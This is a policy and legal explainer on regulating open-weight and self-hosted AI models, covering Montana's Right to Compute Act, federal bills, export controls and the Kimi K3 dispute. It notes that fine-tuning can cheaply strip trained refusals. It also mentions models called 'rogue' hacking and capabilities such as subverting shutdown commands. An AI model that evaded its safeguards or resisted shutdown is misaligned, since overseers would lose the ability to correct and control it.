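# Legal restrictions on self-hosted and open-weight AI models: defaults, exceptions and review

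## What open-weight and self-hosted models are

Open-weight AI models are models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights and run the model without going back to the developer. DeepSeek in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France have all released open-weight models. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Most people use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini this way. Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, outside the developer's service.

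Governments usually regulate a product through the company that supplies it. This works reasonably well for a closed model, because every request passes through the supplier or its licensed host, but much less well for an open-weight model on a private machine. Most of the legal difficulty with such models comes from this limitation.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and uses the result to predict the next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. At the start of training they are random and the predictions are nonsense. The developer's computers then run the model over an enormous amount of text, measure the error in each prediction, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, ∂*L*/∂*w*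 is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After enough of these steps the model can translate, summarise and write programs without anyone having written rules for those tasks.

A trained model is a file of weights. DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running the model at a useful speed takes a rack of expensive chips. Many open-weight models are far smaller. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, and found that some were about 400 times the size of others. The smallest of these run on a laptop.

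Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a finished model, using a much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts so that it drafts in house style. Developers also use fine-tuning to build in safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. They train the model on such requests paired with refusals until it refuses most requests of that kind. Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Software on the developer's servers scans requests and answers, and staff can close the account of someone who keeps asking about nerve agents.

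Published weights include the model's trained refusals, but not the developer's scanning software or its power to close accounts. Because the refusals are only patterns in the weights, further fine-tuning can undo them. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of this as "minimal". They also cite research showing that people with harmless aims can accidentally weaken a model's safety training while adapting it, and standard tests often miss the change.

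### One model, from training to private use

Control of an open-weight model changes over time. In *Responsibility follows control*, on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, describes the parties a model passes between. R1 is a convenient example.

While DeepSeek was training R1, it controlled the data and the testing, and it could have delayed releasing the weights or kept them private.

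When DeepSeek published R1's weights on Hugging Face, Hugging Face also gained some control over their distribution. A repository can scan uploaded files, show visitors where a model came from, and restrict who may download it. DeepSeek could still improve its own service or write a stricter licence for its next model. Its only remaining control over the published file was legal, and it had released R1 under a standard software licence that permits nearly anything.

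Licence terms vary by model, so a hospital that downloads one model may have to accept much tighter terms than it would for another. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, lists limits on commercial use and on volume, branding requirements, and bans on using a model's output to train a competitor. But the developer can't see whether the hospital complies. Meta's licence terms prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

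The hospital's engineers now fine-tune R1 on medical notes. The resulting model differs somewhat from the one DeepSeek tested, and its strengths and weaknesses come partly from the engineers' changes. They could also publish their version, which other people could then modify.

The last step is private use. The hospital connects the model to patient records, chooses which tools it can operate, decides which actions need a doctor's approval and keeps the logs. Buytaert emphasizes this step. A model can generate a command to delete a record, but the command runs only if the permissions set by the hospital allow it. He concludes that each party should have legal duties for the choices it controls.

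This seems right for the hospital. It helps much less with a person who means to do harm, because that person may be the fine-tuner, product builder and user, and has no reason to install an approval step. Buytaert concedes a similar point when he writes that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release "could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control."

### Why nobody can undo publication

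A developer can delete its upload, and a repository can take down copies that other people have posted, but neither step removes the files already on private disks. Anyone who has the weights can easily make an identical copy and upload it elsewhere. Recalling a model would mean finding every holder, without a list of who they are, and persuading or forcing each one to delete the file.

The developer cannot monitor private copies either. Running a model is arithmetic on a local file and needs no internet connection, so no requests or answers have to reach DeepSeek. The drafters of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, acknowledged this problem. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code instead encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who will build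 on the model.

Updates have the same weakness. A few months after R1 came out, DeepSeek published a much stronger version. Anyone could download it, but the copies people already had didn't change. The same would have been true if the new version had fixed a dangerous flaw. With a hosted model, the company replaces the file on its own servers, and every customer gets the change whether they want it or not.

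Some proposed rules, such as the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives, assume that a developer keeps this kind of control. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the bill would require companies to maintain the technical capacity to cut off users or shut a system down. A company can do that on its own servers, but not for a copy running on someone else's hardware.

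### Why people run models privately

The features of self-hosted models that worry regulators often attract users. No supplier can withdraw the hospital's copy of R1, raise its price or change its behaviour overnight. Buytaert, who runs open-weight models himself, argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data rather than rely on a handful of providers.

Privacy is probably the more common reason among companies with sensitive data. A hosted model requires sending prompts and documents to a third party, while a self-hosted one can run entirely on the company's own systems. Cooley also lists cost as a reason. Fees for hosted models have been rising, and many everyday office tasks don't need the most powerful model, so a free download that is less capable than the best closed models may be enough. Researchers value being able to inspect the weights, alter them and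 see what changes, which a developer's service rarely allows.

An organisation that hosts a model itself becomes responsible for security, access control and monitoring of use. It may also lose the provider's promise, common in contracts for hosted services, to cover certain legal claims over the model's output.

### What open weights and self-hosting do not mean

Most open-weight models are not strictly open source, though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, under a standard licence that grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute it. An open-weight release may include little more than the weights. Without the training data and code, a user can run and fine-tune the model but cannot reproduce it from scratch or check what it was trained on. The licence may also impose restrictions that open-source licences do not. A legal exemption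 for "open-source" models may therefore not cover every model whose weights are public.

Self-hosting is separate from openness. Many companies use open-weight models by paying a provider to run them on its own machines, and that provider can see and refuse requests much as the developer of a closed model can. A company can also license a closed model and run it in its own data centre, as Google allows some customers to do with Gemini. The customer then has most of the privacy of self-hosting, but the developer knows who has the model, holds them to a contract and has not published the weights. A law against publishing weights would not affect that customer, but a law restricting what people may run on their own hardware might.

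### Default rules and exceptions

A default rule is what the law allows or forbids when no special provision applies. For example, anyone may ride a bicycle on a public road without permission, so a motorway closed to cyclists is an exception to a permissive default. The law prohibits driving a car on a public road by default, and a driving licence is an exception that the state grants to people who pass a test.

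The practical difference is who has to act first. A cyclist can use a road unless the authorities act to stop her, while a learner driver must first pass a test. The learner has to wait longer if the test centre is slow or the examiner wrongly fails her.

In the United States, publishing or running an AI model is currently allowed by default. General law still applies, including criminal law and export controls, but no federal statute requires a permit to publish weights or to run a model at home. Steptoe's tracker, which is selective, listed only one enacted federal AI law as of 3 August 2026, and that law covers sexual images published without the subject's consent. Some proposals would keep the permissive default and add exceptions, while others would reverse it so that people need permission first.

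### The laws and drafts, and where they stand

Much of the American material is not law. A discussion draft or an outline has no legal force, and its sponsors circulate it to collect comments. An introduced bill has a number and goes to a committee, but to become law it still has to pass both chambers and, normally, get the president's signature. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

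The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, so the two are easy to confuse. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a draft for comment ahead of formal introduction, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the draft mainly concerned the oversight of frontier models (the most advanced ones), but it also covered workforce programmes, fraud penalties and school AI literacy.

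On 23 July the two members and four colleagues introduced the oversight part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) compared the texts and found that the sponsors had dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers and added a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model. On 19 November Trahan announced an updated version, releasing a summary and promising the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. If passed, the July version would override parts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with a similar Illinois measure, SB 315.

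The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors announced an outline in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

| Law or draft | Jurisdiction | Status in December 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Compute Act (SB 212) | Montana | In force since 2025 | Limits on the state's power to restrict private computing |
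| AI Act | European Union | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Duties for AI providers, with a partial exemption for open-source models |
| SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 | Duties similar to California's |
| Great American AI Act | United States | Discussion draft, June 2026; not law | Broad federal framework for AI |
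| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Bill, introduced July 2026; not law; updated text to follow | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for frontier models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | United States | Bill, introduced July 2026; not law | Capacity to shut down dangerous systems |
| SAFE AI Act | United States | Outline, November 2026; not law | Federal AI safety rules |
| Schatz-Warner-Kim bill | United States | Senate proposal; not law | AI proposal from Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim |
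| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | United States | Bill, introduced September 2026; not law | Ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced development |
| Draft export list | China | Draft, October 2026; exporters must register in the meantime | Export controls on 23 AI technologies |

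## Laws that begin from a right to run software privately

Americans are free to run a model at home mostly because no law prohibits it. To protect that freedom more firmly, Montana's legislators passed a statute in 2025 that requires the state to justify any rule restricting what people own or run on their own computers. Legislators elsewhere have since tried to copy it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want Congress to start with a ban on AI systems that have certain capabilities.

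### What Montana enacted

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) has been in force since the governor signed it on 16 April 2025. It opens with the legislature's finding that the state constitution's two guarantees of property and free expression also contain "a fundamental right to own and make use of technological tools", including computational resources.

The definition of computational resources covers any tool, technology, system or infrastructure, digital or analog, that helps with any form of computation or data processing. The listed examples include hardware, software, cryptography and machine learning. Both a laptop and a file of model weights stored on it qualify.

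The Act protects the ability "to privately own or make use of" these resources for lawful purposes. This plainly covers a Montana hospital that runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers. It is less clear whether it covers DeepSeek when the company uploads weights for strangers to download. Publishing weights is not private ownership, and it is not obviously private use, although a lawyer could argue that uploading files is one way to make use of a computer.

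The lawful-purpose condition also raises a problem, because the right would protect nothing if the state could defeat it simply by declaring a use unlawful. A court would probably ask whether the owner's purpose would be unlawful without the rule she is challenging. Planning a fraud would be unlawful under that test, but summarising patient notes would be lawful whichever model she used.

Under the test in Section 3, a restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The test applies to laws, ordinances, regulations, permits, tests and administrative practices at every level from state to town. The drafting is awkward because Section 3 describes the restrictions it covers with the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A state lawyer could argue that a challenger must prove such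 an infringement before the test applies. The challenger would point to the findings, where the legislators set out the same test without that clause.

The legislators defined a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that no less restrictive means can achieve. They gave four examples:

- making sure that a critical infrastructure facility under AI control has a risk management policy;
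- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
- stopping nuisances that data centres create for their neighbours.

The list is open-ended, so a court could accept other interests. None of its examples concerns what a model can do. Even the deepfake example targets people who distribute deepfakes, and it would be a weak basis for restricting everyone who owns the software that made them.

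The Act's one requirement is that anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must write a reasonable risk management policy. State law lists 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The requirement is light, since the operator writes the policy after deploying the system and need only consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Act sets no deadline or penalty and requires no inspection.

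A system is critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the legislators left undefined. They also excluded technology that communicates in natural language if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Hosted chatbots normally come with such a policy. R1's licence is too permissive to count as one, so a water company that wanted the exclusion would probably have to write its own policy.

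### How the exceptions widened

Montana state senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, introduced the bill in January 2025. Its first printed version required the government's interest to be a compelling one "in public health or safety", but the enacted text omits those words.

If a state agency wanted to restrict software that floods voters with fake messages from candidates or pieces together people's private records, the first version would have required it to interpret "safety" broadly enough to cover fair elections or privacy. The Act as passed requires an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, which is easier to argue. The deletion therefore gives the state more grounds for restrictions, though it must still prove that a restriction is necessary and narrow. It also removed an odd classification, since the first version listed fraud, a financial harm, as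 an example of a health or safety interest.

The deletion matters little for the dangers most often raised in arguments about open-weight models, such as help with biological weapons, because preventing an epidemic is a public health interest under either wording.

Zolnikov's first version was also much stricter on infrastructure operators. It would have required them to be able to disable an AI system's control of a facility and restore human control within a reasonable time, and to review and test a fallback plan every year. The Montana Legislature's second print, from the Senate committee stage, replaced these requirements with the risk management policy. The list of government actions also no longer includes the word "fee", so a city that charges for heavy computing can argue that the Act does not apply to the charge.

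LegiScan's *Creating the Right to Compute Act* (2025) lists only one round of amendments, made in the Senate's energy and technology committee on 25 February. Taylor Barkley, policy director of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, apparently missed them and published a column on 18 March praising the shutdown requirement as a key feature of the bill. The institute later attached the column to *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), its testimony on a similar Ohio bill.

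The Senate passed the amended bill 50–0 and the House passed it 61–38. Barkley has described these votes as strongly bipartisan, which is true of the Senate. *2025 Capitol Tracker* reports that only three Democrats voted for the bill in the House (Olness and Dietrich, 2025). All eight Democrats on the House committee had backed it a week earlier.

### Strict scrutiny, applied to an invented ban

When someone challenges an ordinary regulation in an American court, such as a food hygiene rule, the government normally needs only a rational reason for it. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and courts mostly use it for laws that burden fundamental rights, including many laws that restrict speech because of its content. MultiState identifies the test in section 3 of Montana's law as strict scrutiny and notes that the government bears the burden of proof and finds the test very difficult to satisfy.

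Suppose Montana's health department bans private possession of the weights of Larch-2, an imaginary open-weight model. A laboratory has reported that Larch-2 gave useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. A veterinarian in Bozeman who uses the model to write up her cases challenges the ban.

The court would first check whether the Act applies. It does, because the weights are a computational resource, the vet owns a copy, her purpose is lawful and the department is part of the state government. The department then has to prove its case, so the vet does not have to prove that Larch-2 is harmless.

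The department's interest is preventing an epidemic, which is about as compelling as an interest can be. It does not matter that the legislators left it off their list of examples. If the department had acted to protect local typists from competition, it would probably lose at this point.

Then the department must show that the ban is "demonstrably necessary". One laboratory report may not be enough, especially if people can get the same advice from other free models or a textbook. The court would ask how much danger Larch-2 adds and how much of it the ban would remove. A rule that names one model may miss a fine-tuned copy uploaded under another name. Lawyers call such a rule under-inclusive, and judges tend to treat large gaps as a sign that a rule does not really serve its stated purpose.

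The ban is also too broad. It covers the vet, a hospital and a university laboratory that studies safeguards, though none of them is growing viruses. A narrowly tailored rule would not apply to most of them.

Last, the court would ask whether a milder measure would work. The state could punish people who try to make biological weapons, control the sale of the materials, or require owners of Larch-2 to store it securely. The department has to explain why each of these would fail. Its best answer is that punishment comes too late for the victims of an epidemic, and that nobody can recall the file once people have copied it. The ban as written would probably fail, but with strong test results, a court might accept that answer for a better rule, perhaps one that exempted approved laboratories and covered modified copies with the same ability.

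Supporters of the Act would welcome this result. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Barkley argues that the state should "punish harmful conduct, not generalized capability". He points out that Americans have long had broad access to computers and that the authorities still prosecute people who misuse them. He also rejects the complaint that a right to compute prevents regulators from acting, because they can still act when they have a good enough reason.

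This argument is convincing for fraud and harassment, where a court can punish the offender and perhaps compensate the victim. It is less convincing for a rare event that could kill thousands of people, because the state would want to prevent the first one and would have to prove the danger without a past case as evidence. Whether the Act blocks sensible precautions therefore depends on how much evidence judges demand under the word "demonstrably", which the legislators did not define.

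### Copies in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislators, adopted a version of Montana's law in August 2025. R Street Institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls the two texts essentially identical, but they differ in one substantive way. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* drops the duty to write a risk policy for AI-controlled infrastructure, though it keeps such policies as an example of a compelling interest. A state that enacted the model bill could still impose the duty later.

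| Text | Status | Whom it would bind or binds | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | In force since April 2025 | State and local government | Private ownership and use |
| Arizona HB 2342 | Signed in April 2025 | Local government | An individual's computing at home |
| ALEC model bill | Model text; no legal force | State and local government | Private ownership and use |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | House rejected it in January 2026 | State and local government, including the legislature | Access to computing and its use |
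| New Hampshire HB 1124 | House passed it in March 2026; Senate sent it for study in May; not law | State and local government | Private ownership and use |
| Ohio HB 392 | House committee approved it in June 2026; no House vote by August; not law | State agencies and local government | Use, development, deployment and possession |

New Hampshire came closest to joining Montana, and its legislators considered two different texts. One, CACR 6, would have amended the state constitution to say that the right to use computing resources "shall not be infringed". The committee voted 17 to 0 to recommend against it, as Plural Policy's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) records. The House killed it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025).

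Two months later the same chamber passed HB 1124, an ordinary bill, also by voice vote. Representative Keith Ammon sponsored both. New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026) adds the state constitution's right to privacy, which suits self-hosting well, to the rights of property and expression. It also fixes Montana's awkward clause, so that a challenger would not have to prove a separate infringement first.

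ALEC Action told legislators in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* that the bill would make New Hampshire the second state to recognise the right. But the Senate's judiciary committee voted 5–0 to send the bill for interim study, and the full Senate agreed on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court docket.

The Ohio General Assembly's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is stronger than Montana's Act in one respect because it protects "development" and "deployment" as well as use and possession, which gives people who fine-tune models a clearer claim. It also copies an apparent mistake from Montana's Act, recommending an international AI standard numbered 4200 when the intended standard seems to be ISO/IEC 42001. The committee reported an amended version on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025).

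### Whom these laws bind and whom they help

None of these laws would stop the federal government from restricting a model. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Montana legislators included a section in their Act confirming that it does not preempt federal law.

The legislators could not bind their successors either. Suppose the next legislature bans Larch-2 by statute, in place of the health department's rule. Although the Right to Compute Act applies to "any law", a court normally follows the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes of equal rank, and the legislators could remove any doubt by adding a sentence that exempts the ban from the Act. The vet would then have to argue that the ban violates the constitution itself. The 2025 findings might help her a little, as evidence of how legislators understood the constitution, but judges decide what it means.

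A constitutional amendment such as CACR 6 would have given her a much better case, but New Hampshire's representatives rejected that text and passed one that any later legislature could repeal. Ohio's bill makes the limit explicit by excluding the general assembly from its definition of a state agency. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the committee in *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) that a right to compute requires a legislature to weigh the burdens of heavy-handed bills. The text that the committee approved imposes no such requirement, which undercuts part of the case for the bill.

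That leaves state agencies and local governments. Montana's code puts the test from the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025) in a chapter about state agency actions that affect private property. The index in Counsel Stack's *Montana Statutes* lists a section in the same chapter on suits to invalidate agency action, and the legislators specified that the chapter's provisions apply to the Act. The vet may therefore have an existing way to sue the health department. It is less clear how she would sue a city, since the Act has no procedure of its own. Barkley asked Ohio's legislators to include one in their bill, but the version they reported in June 2026 does not have it.

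On paper, the laws protect an individual with a laptop as much as a company with a data center. Zolnikov told the Daily Montanan, in *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, that he wanted to avoid "falling in the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)". He preferred to allow AI first and then restrict it "in a narrow, detailed way".

Even so, data centres come up repeatedly in debates over these laws. Zolnikov's previous law in this area, from 2023, protected Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules. Barkley recommends a right to compute partly because it would help states compete for data-centre projects. The Reason Foundation objected that hostile towns might use Ohio's exception for public nuisances to raise data centres' energy rates and extract revenue from them. New Hampshire's House passed HB 1124 in the same week that it killed proposed safeguards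 for data centres and AI, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*.

Data-centre owners will probably benefit first, because town councils and state agencies often make decisions about zoning, noise and electricity but rarely take an interest in what is on someone's hard drive. The owner of a large site also has more reason to pay for a lawsuit. For a private person, Montana's Act is more like insurance against a future agency rule of the Larch-2 kind. Arizona's law applies more directly to individuals because it stops local governments from restricting computing at a person's residence, though MultiState notes that it was mainly for cryptocurrency miners.

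### Starting from regulation, or from a ban

The European Union also lets people run models without prior permission, but its legislators need not meet a test like Montana's before they regulate. Under the AI Act, an AI system is lawful unless a provision forbids it or attaches conditions. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places duties on providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, with lighter duties for some open-source ones. Someone who runs a model at home for purely personal reasons is exempt from the duties that apply to professional users. A company that thinks a rule goes too far can argue in court that it is disproportionate, but European judges usually defer to legislators on such questions much more than courts applying strict scrutiny do.

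The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026), would reverse the default for the most capable systems. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

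Nobody could develop or deploy either kind. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a model review process. An individual who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

The phrase about easy modification matters a great deal for open-weight models because anyone can fine-tune them. A model that doesn't meet the definition at release might still be covered if a little further training would make it do so. A person who ran such a model at home would probably be "deploying" it. The new agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, though it is hard to see how this could be done once the weights are public.

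Critics object that the bill would ban AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits on the bill's list. The sponsors' summary strongly supports this objection. The first definition requires only human-level performance over a broad range of tasks, whereas most people use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond human ability. A current model that writes software, drafts contracts and answers medical questions as well as many professionals arguably qualifies, and a crime that carries 20 years in prison should be defined more clearly than that.

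The sponsors think the danger has already begun to appear. When they announced their plan on 3 September, they cited recent hackings by "rogue" models, according to a report from The Hill in Slashdot's *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings* (2026). They compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which apply even if no weapon is detonated. Sanders also argued for caution in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

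On this view, some overlap with existing models is a reason to act. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks, so modified versions of some current models might remain legal. But a definition based on those capabilities would be much narrower than one based on general human-level performance, so the criticism is strong against the bill's wording but weaker against banning particular dangerous capabilities. Reason reported that by November Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

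If the bill passed and Larch-2 met its definition, the vet in Bozeman would have to stop using the model. Prosecutors would not have to show that her copy endangered anyone or that a milder rule would have failed. Montana's Act would not give her a defence, because the ban would be federal law.

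## Where a restriction can be applied

A restriction on an open-weight model can apply to the developer that publishes it, the websites and cloud companies that host it, the companies and agencies that use it, or the people who keep it at home. It can also apply to exports and imports, or to the chips the model needs. The choice determines whether anyone would notice a breach and which copies the rule misses. American officials faced this choice in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled the best American ones in some tests.

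### Publication by the developer

Publishing weights is a public act, so a breach of a publication ban is easy to spot. Such a ban is also the only kind of rule that can keep a model from everyone, provided that it takes effect before the upload and the government has power over the developer.

No federal statute in force requires a permit to publish model weights. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, and a bill from Sanders and Casar would ban the most capable systems, but neither bill is law. A 2025 export rule on model weights exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025 (*The Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration also has an AI framework that it had not published by mid-October 2026. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and says outsiders do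 not know which models it covers. Any permit requirement would raise the question of whether weights are speech, which Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers unsettled.

American law has little power over a developer in Beijing. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's support for open weights partly exploits the lack of American legal tools for regulating them once published. A publication ban would also not cover stolen weights or models released before it took effect.

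### Hosting by model libraries and clouds

Hugging Face and the large cloud companies list the models they offer, so an official could check much of their compliance online. The Commerce Department can already prohibit transactions in technology from foreign adversaries under its Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme, and this power could apply to these companies.

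Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department barred the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law compelled it to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department prohibited a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. It could similarly restrict Moonshot alone or a class of Chinese models, perhaps defined by their results in security tests.

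Neither approach would work against an American model. The ICTS programme also rests on an emergency-powers statute that exempts "information or informational materials". Two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and Hugging Face could argue that it also covers model weights.

K3's licence would strengthen the government's case against the largest hosts. According to Just Security, a company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. A business agreement with a Chinese company is much closer than a free download to what the ICTS programme normally covers.

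A hosting ban does not cover foreign websites, file-sharing networks or copies already on private disks. It may also miss a customer who rents a server and loads the weights herself, because the cloud company normally bills for machine time without checking which model she runs.

### The hardware needed to run it

A large model is of little use without the chips to run it. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in an interview, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026), that K3 is too large for an ordinary laptop or desktop. It needs advanced chips, and American firms make almost all of them. McGuire wants export controls that forbid anyone in the world to run Chinese models on those chips.

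The rules in force do much less. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it says is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Thailand and Malaysia, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers.

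Chip sellers and data-centre operators have to comply, and officials can check sales records and customer lists. This should make it harder for Moonshot to train K3's successor, but it does not stop an American company from running K3. Enforcing McGuire's version would require finding out what each customer was computing, which is far more intrusive than asking who the customer is. Models small enough to run on a laptop would escape both restrictions.

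### Use by government

Governments have the most power over their own computers. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that federal and state officials were restricting DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release. The broadest measure came in October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

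One law that allows such orders is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* explains that DHS can use it to exclude products from civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence have the same power over their own agencies. The orders also apply to contractors, who must check for new ones at least every three months, according to Mondaq's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains*. Procurement rules already ban TikTok from government and contractor technology, according to DHS guidance.

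An agency can search its own machines for a forbidden file and discipline whoever put it there. The October order does not cover Chinese models from other developers, including K3. Representative John Moolenaar's No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems, but Congress had not passed it when the order came out.

### Private possession

No federal law in force forbids people to keep a model's weights at home, though the Sanders-Casar bill might do so for the most capable models. Police would normally find the file only if they already had a reason to search the computer, and finding every copy would mean inspecting millions of private disks. Even McGuire, who wants to ban Chinese models, would leave individual downloaders alone. He says earlier American import bans did not send such people to prison and this one should not either.

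### Kimi K3 and the proposed ban on Chinese models

Officials had considered acting against Chinese models before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), they discussed four measures in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist;
- publishing a security advisory that would discourage American companies from using their models;
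- issuing an executive order that would allow companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- using the Commerce Department's supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four, but the blacklist idea soon returned. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms, but the administration had held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

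Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But McGuire says a joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities.

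On 20 July Axios reported that the push for a ban had revived. Several of its opponents had left the administration, and cybersecurity fears had grown. Two days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable (training its own model on Fable's outputs) on an industrial scale. He also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations could be "on the table", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and called distillation common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

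Truth on the Market objects that the alleged wrongs were fraudulent access to Fable and chip smuggling, neither of which has anything to do with publishing weights. This seems right, because building a closed Chinese model the same way would have wronged Anthropic just as much.

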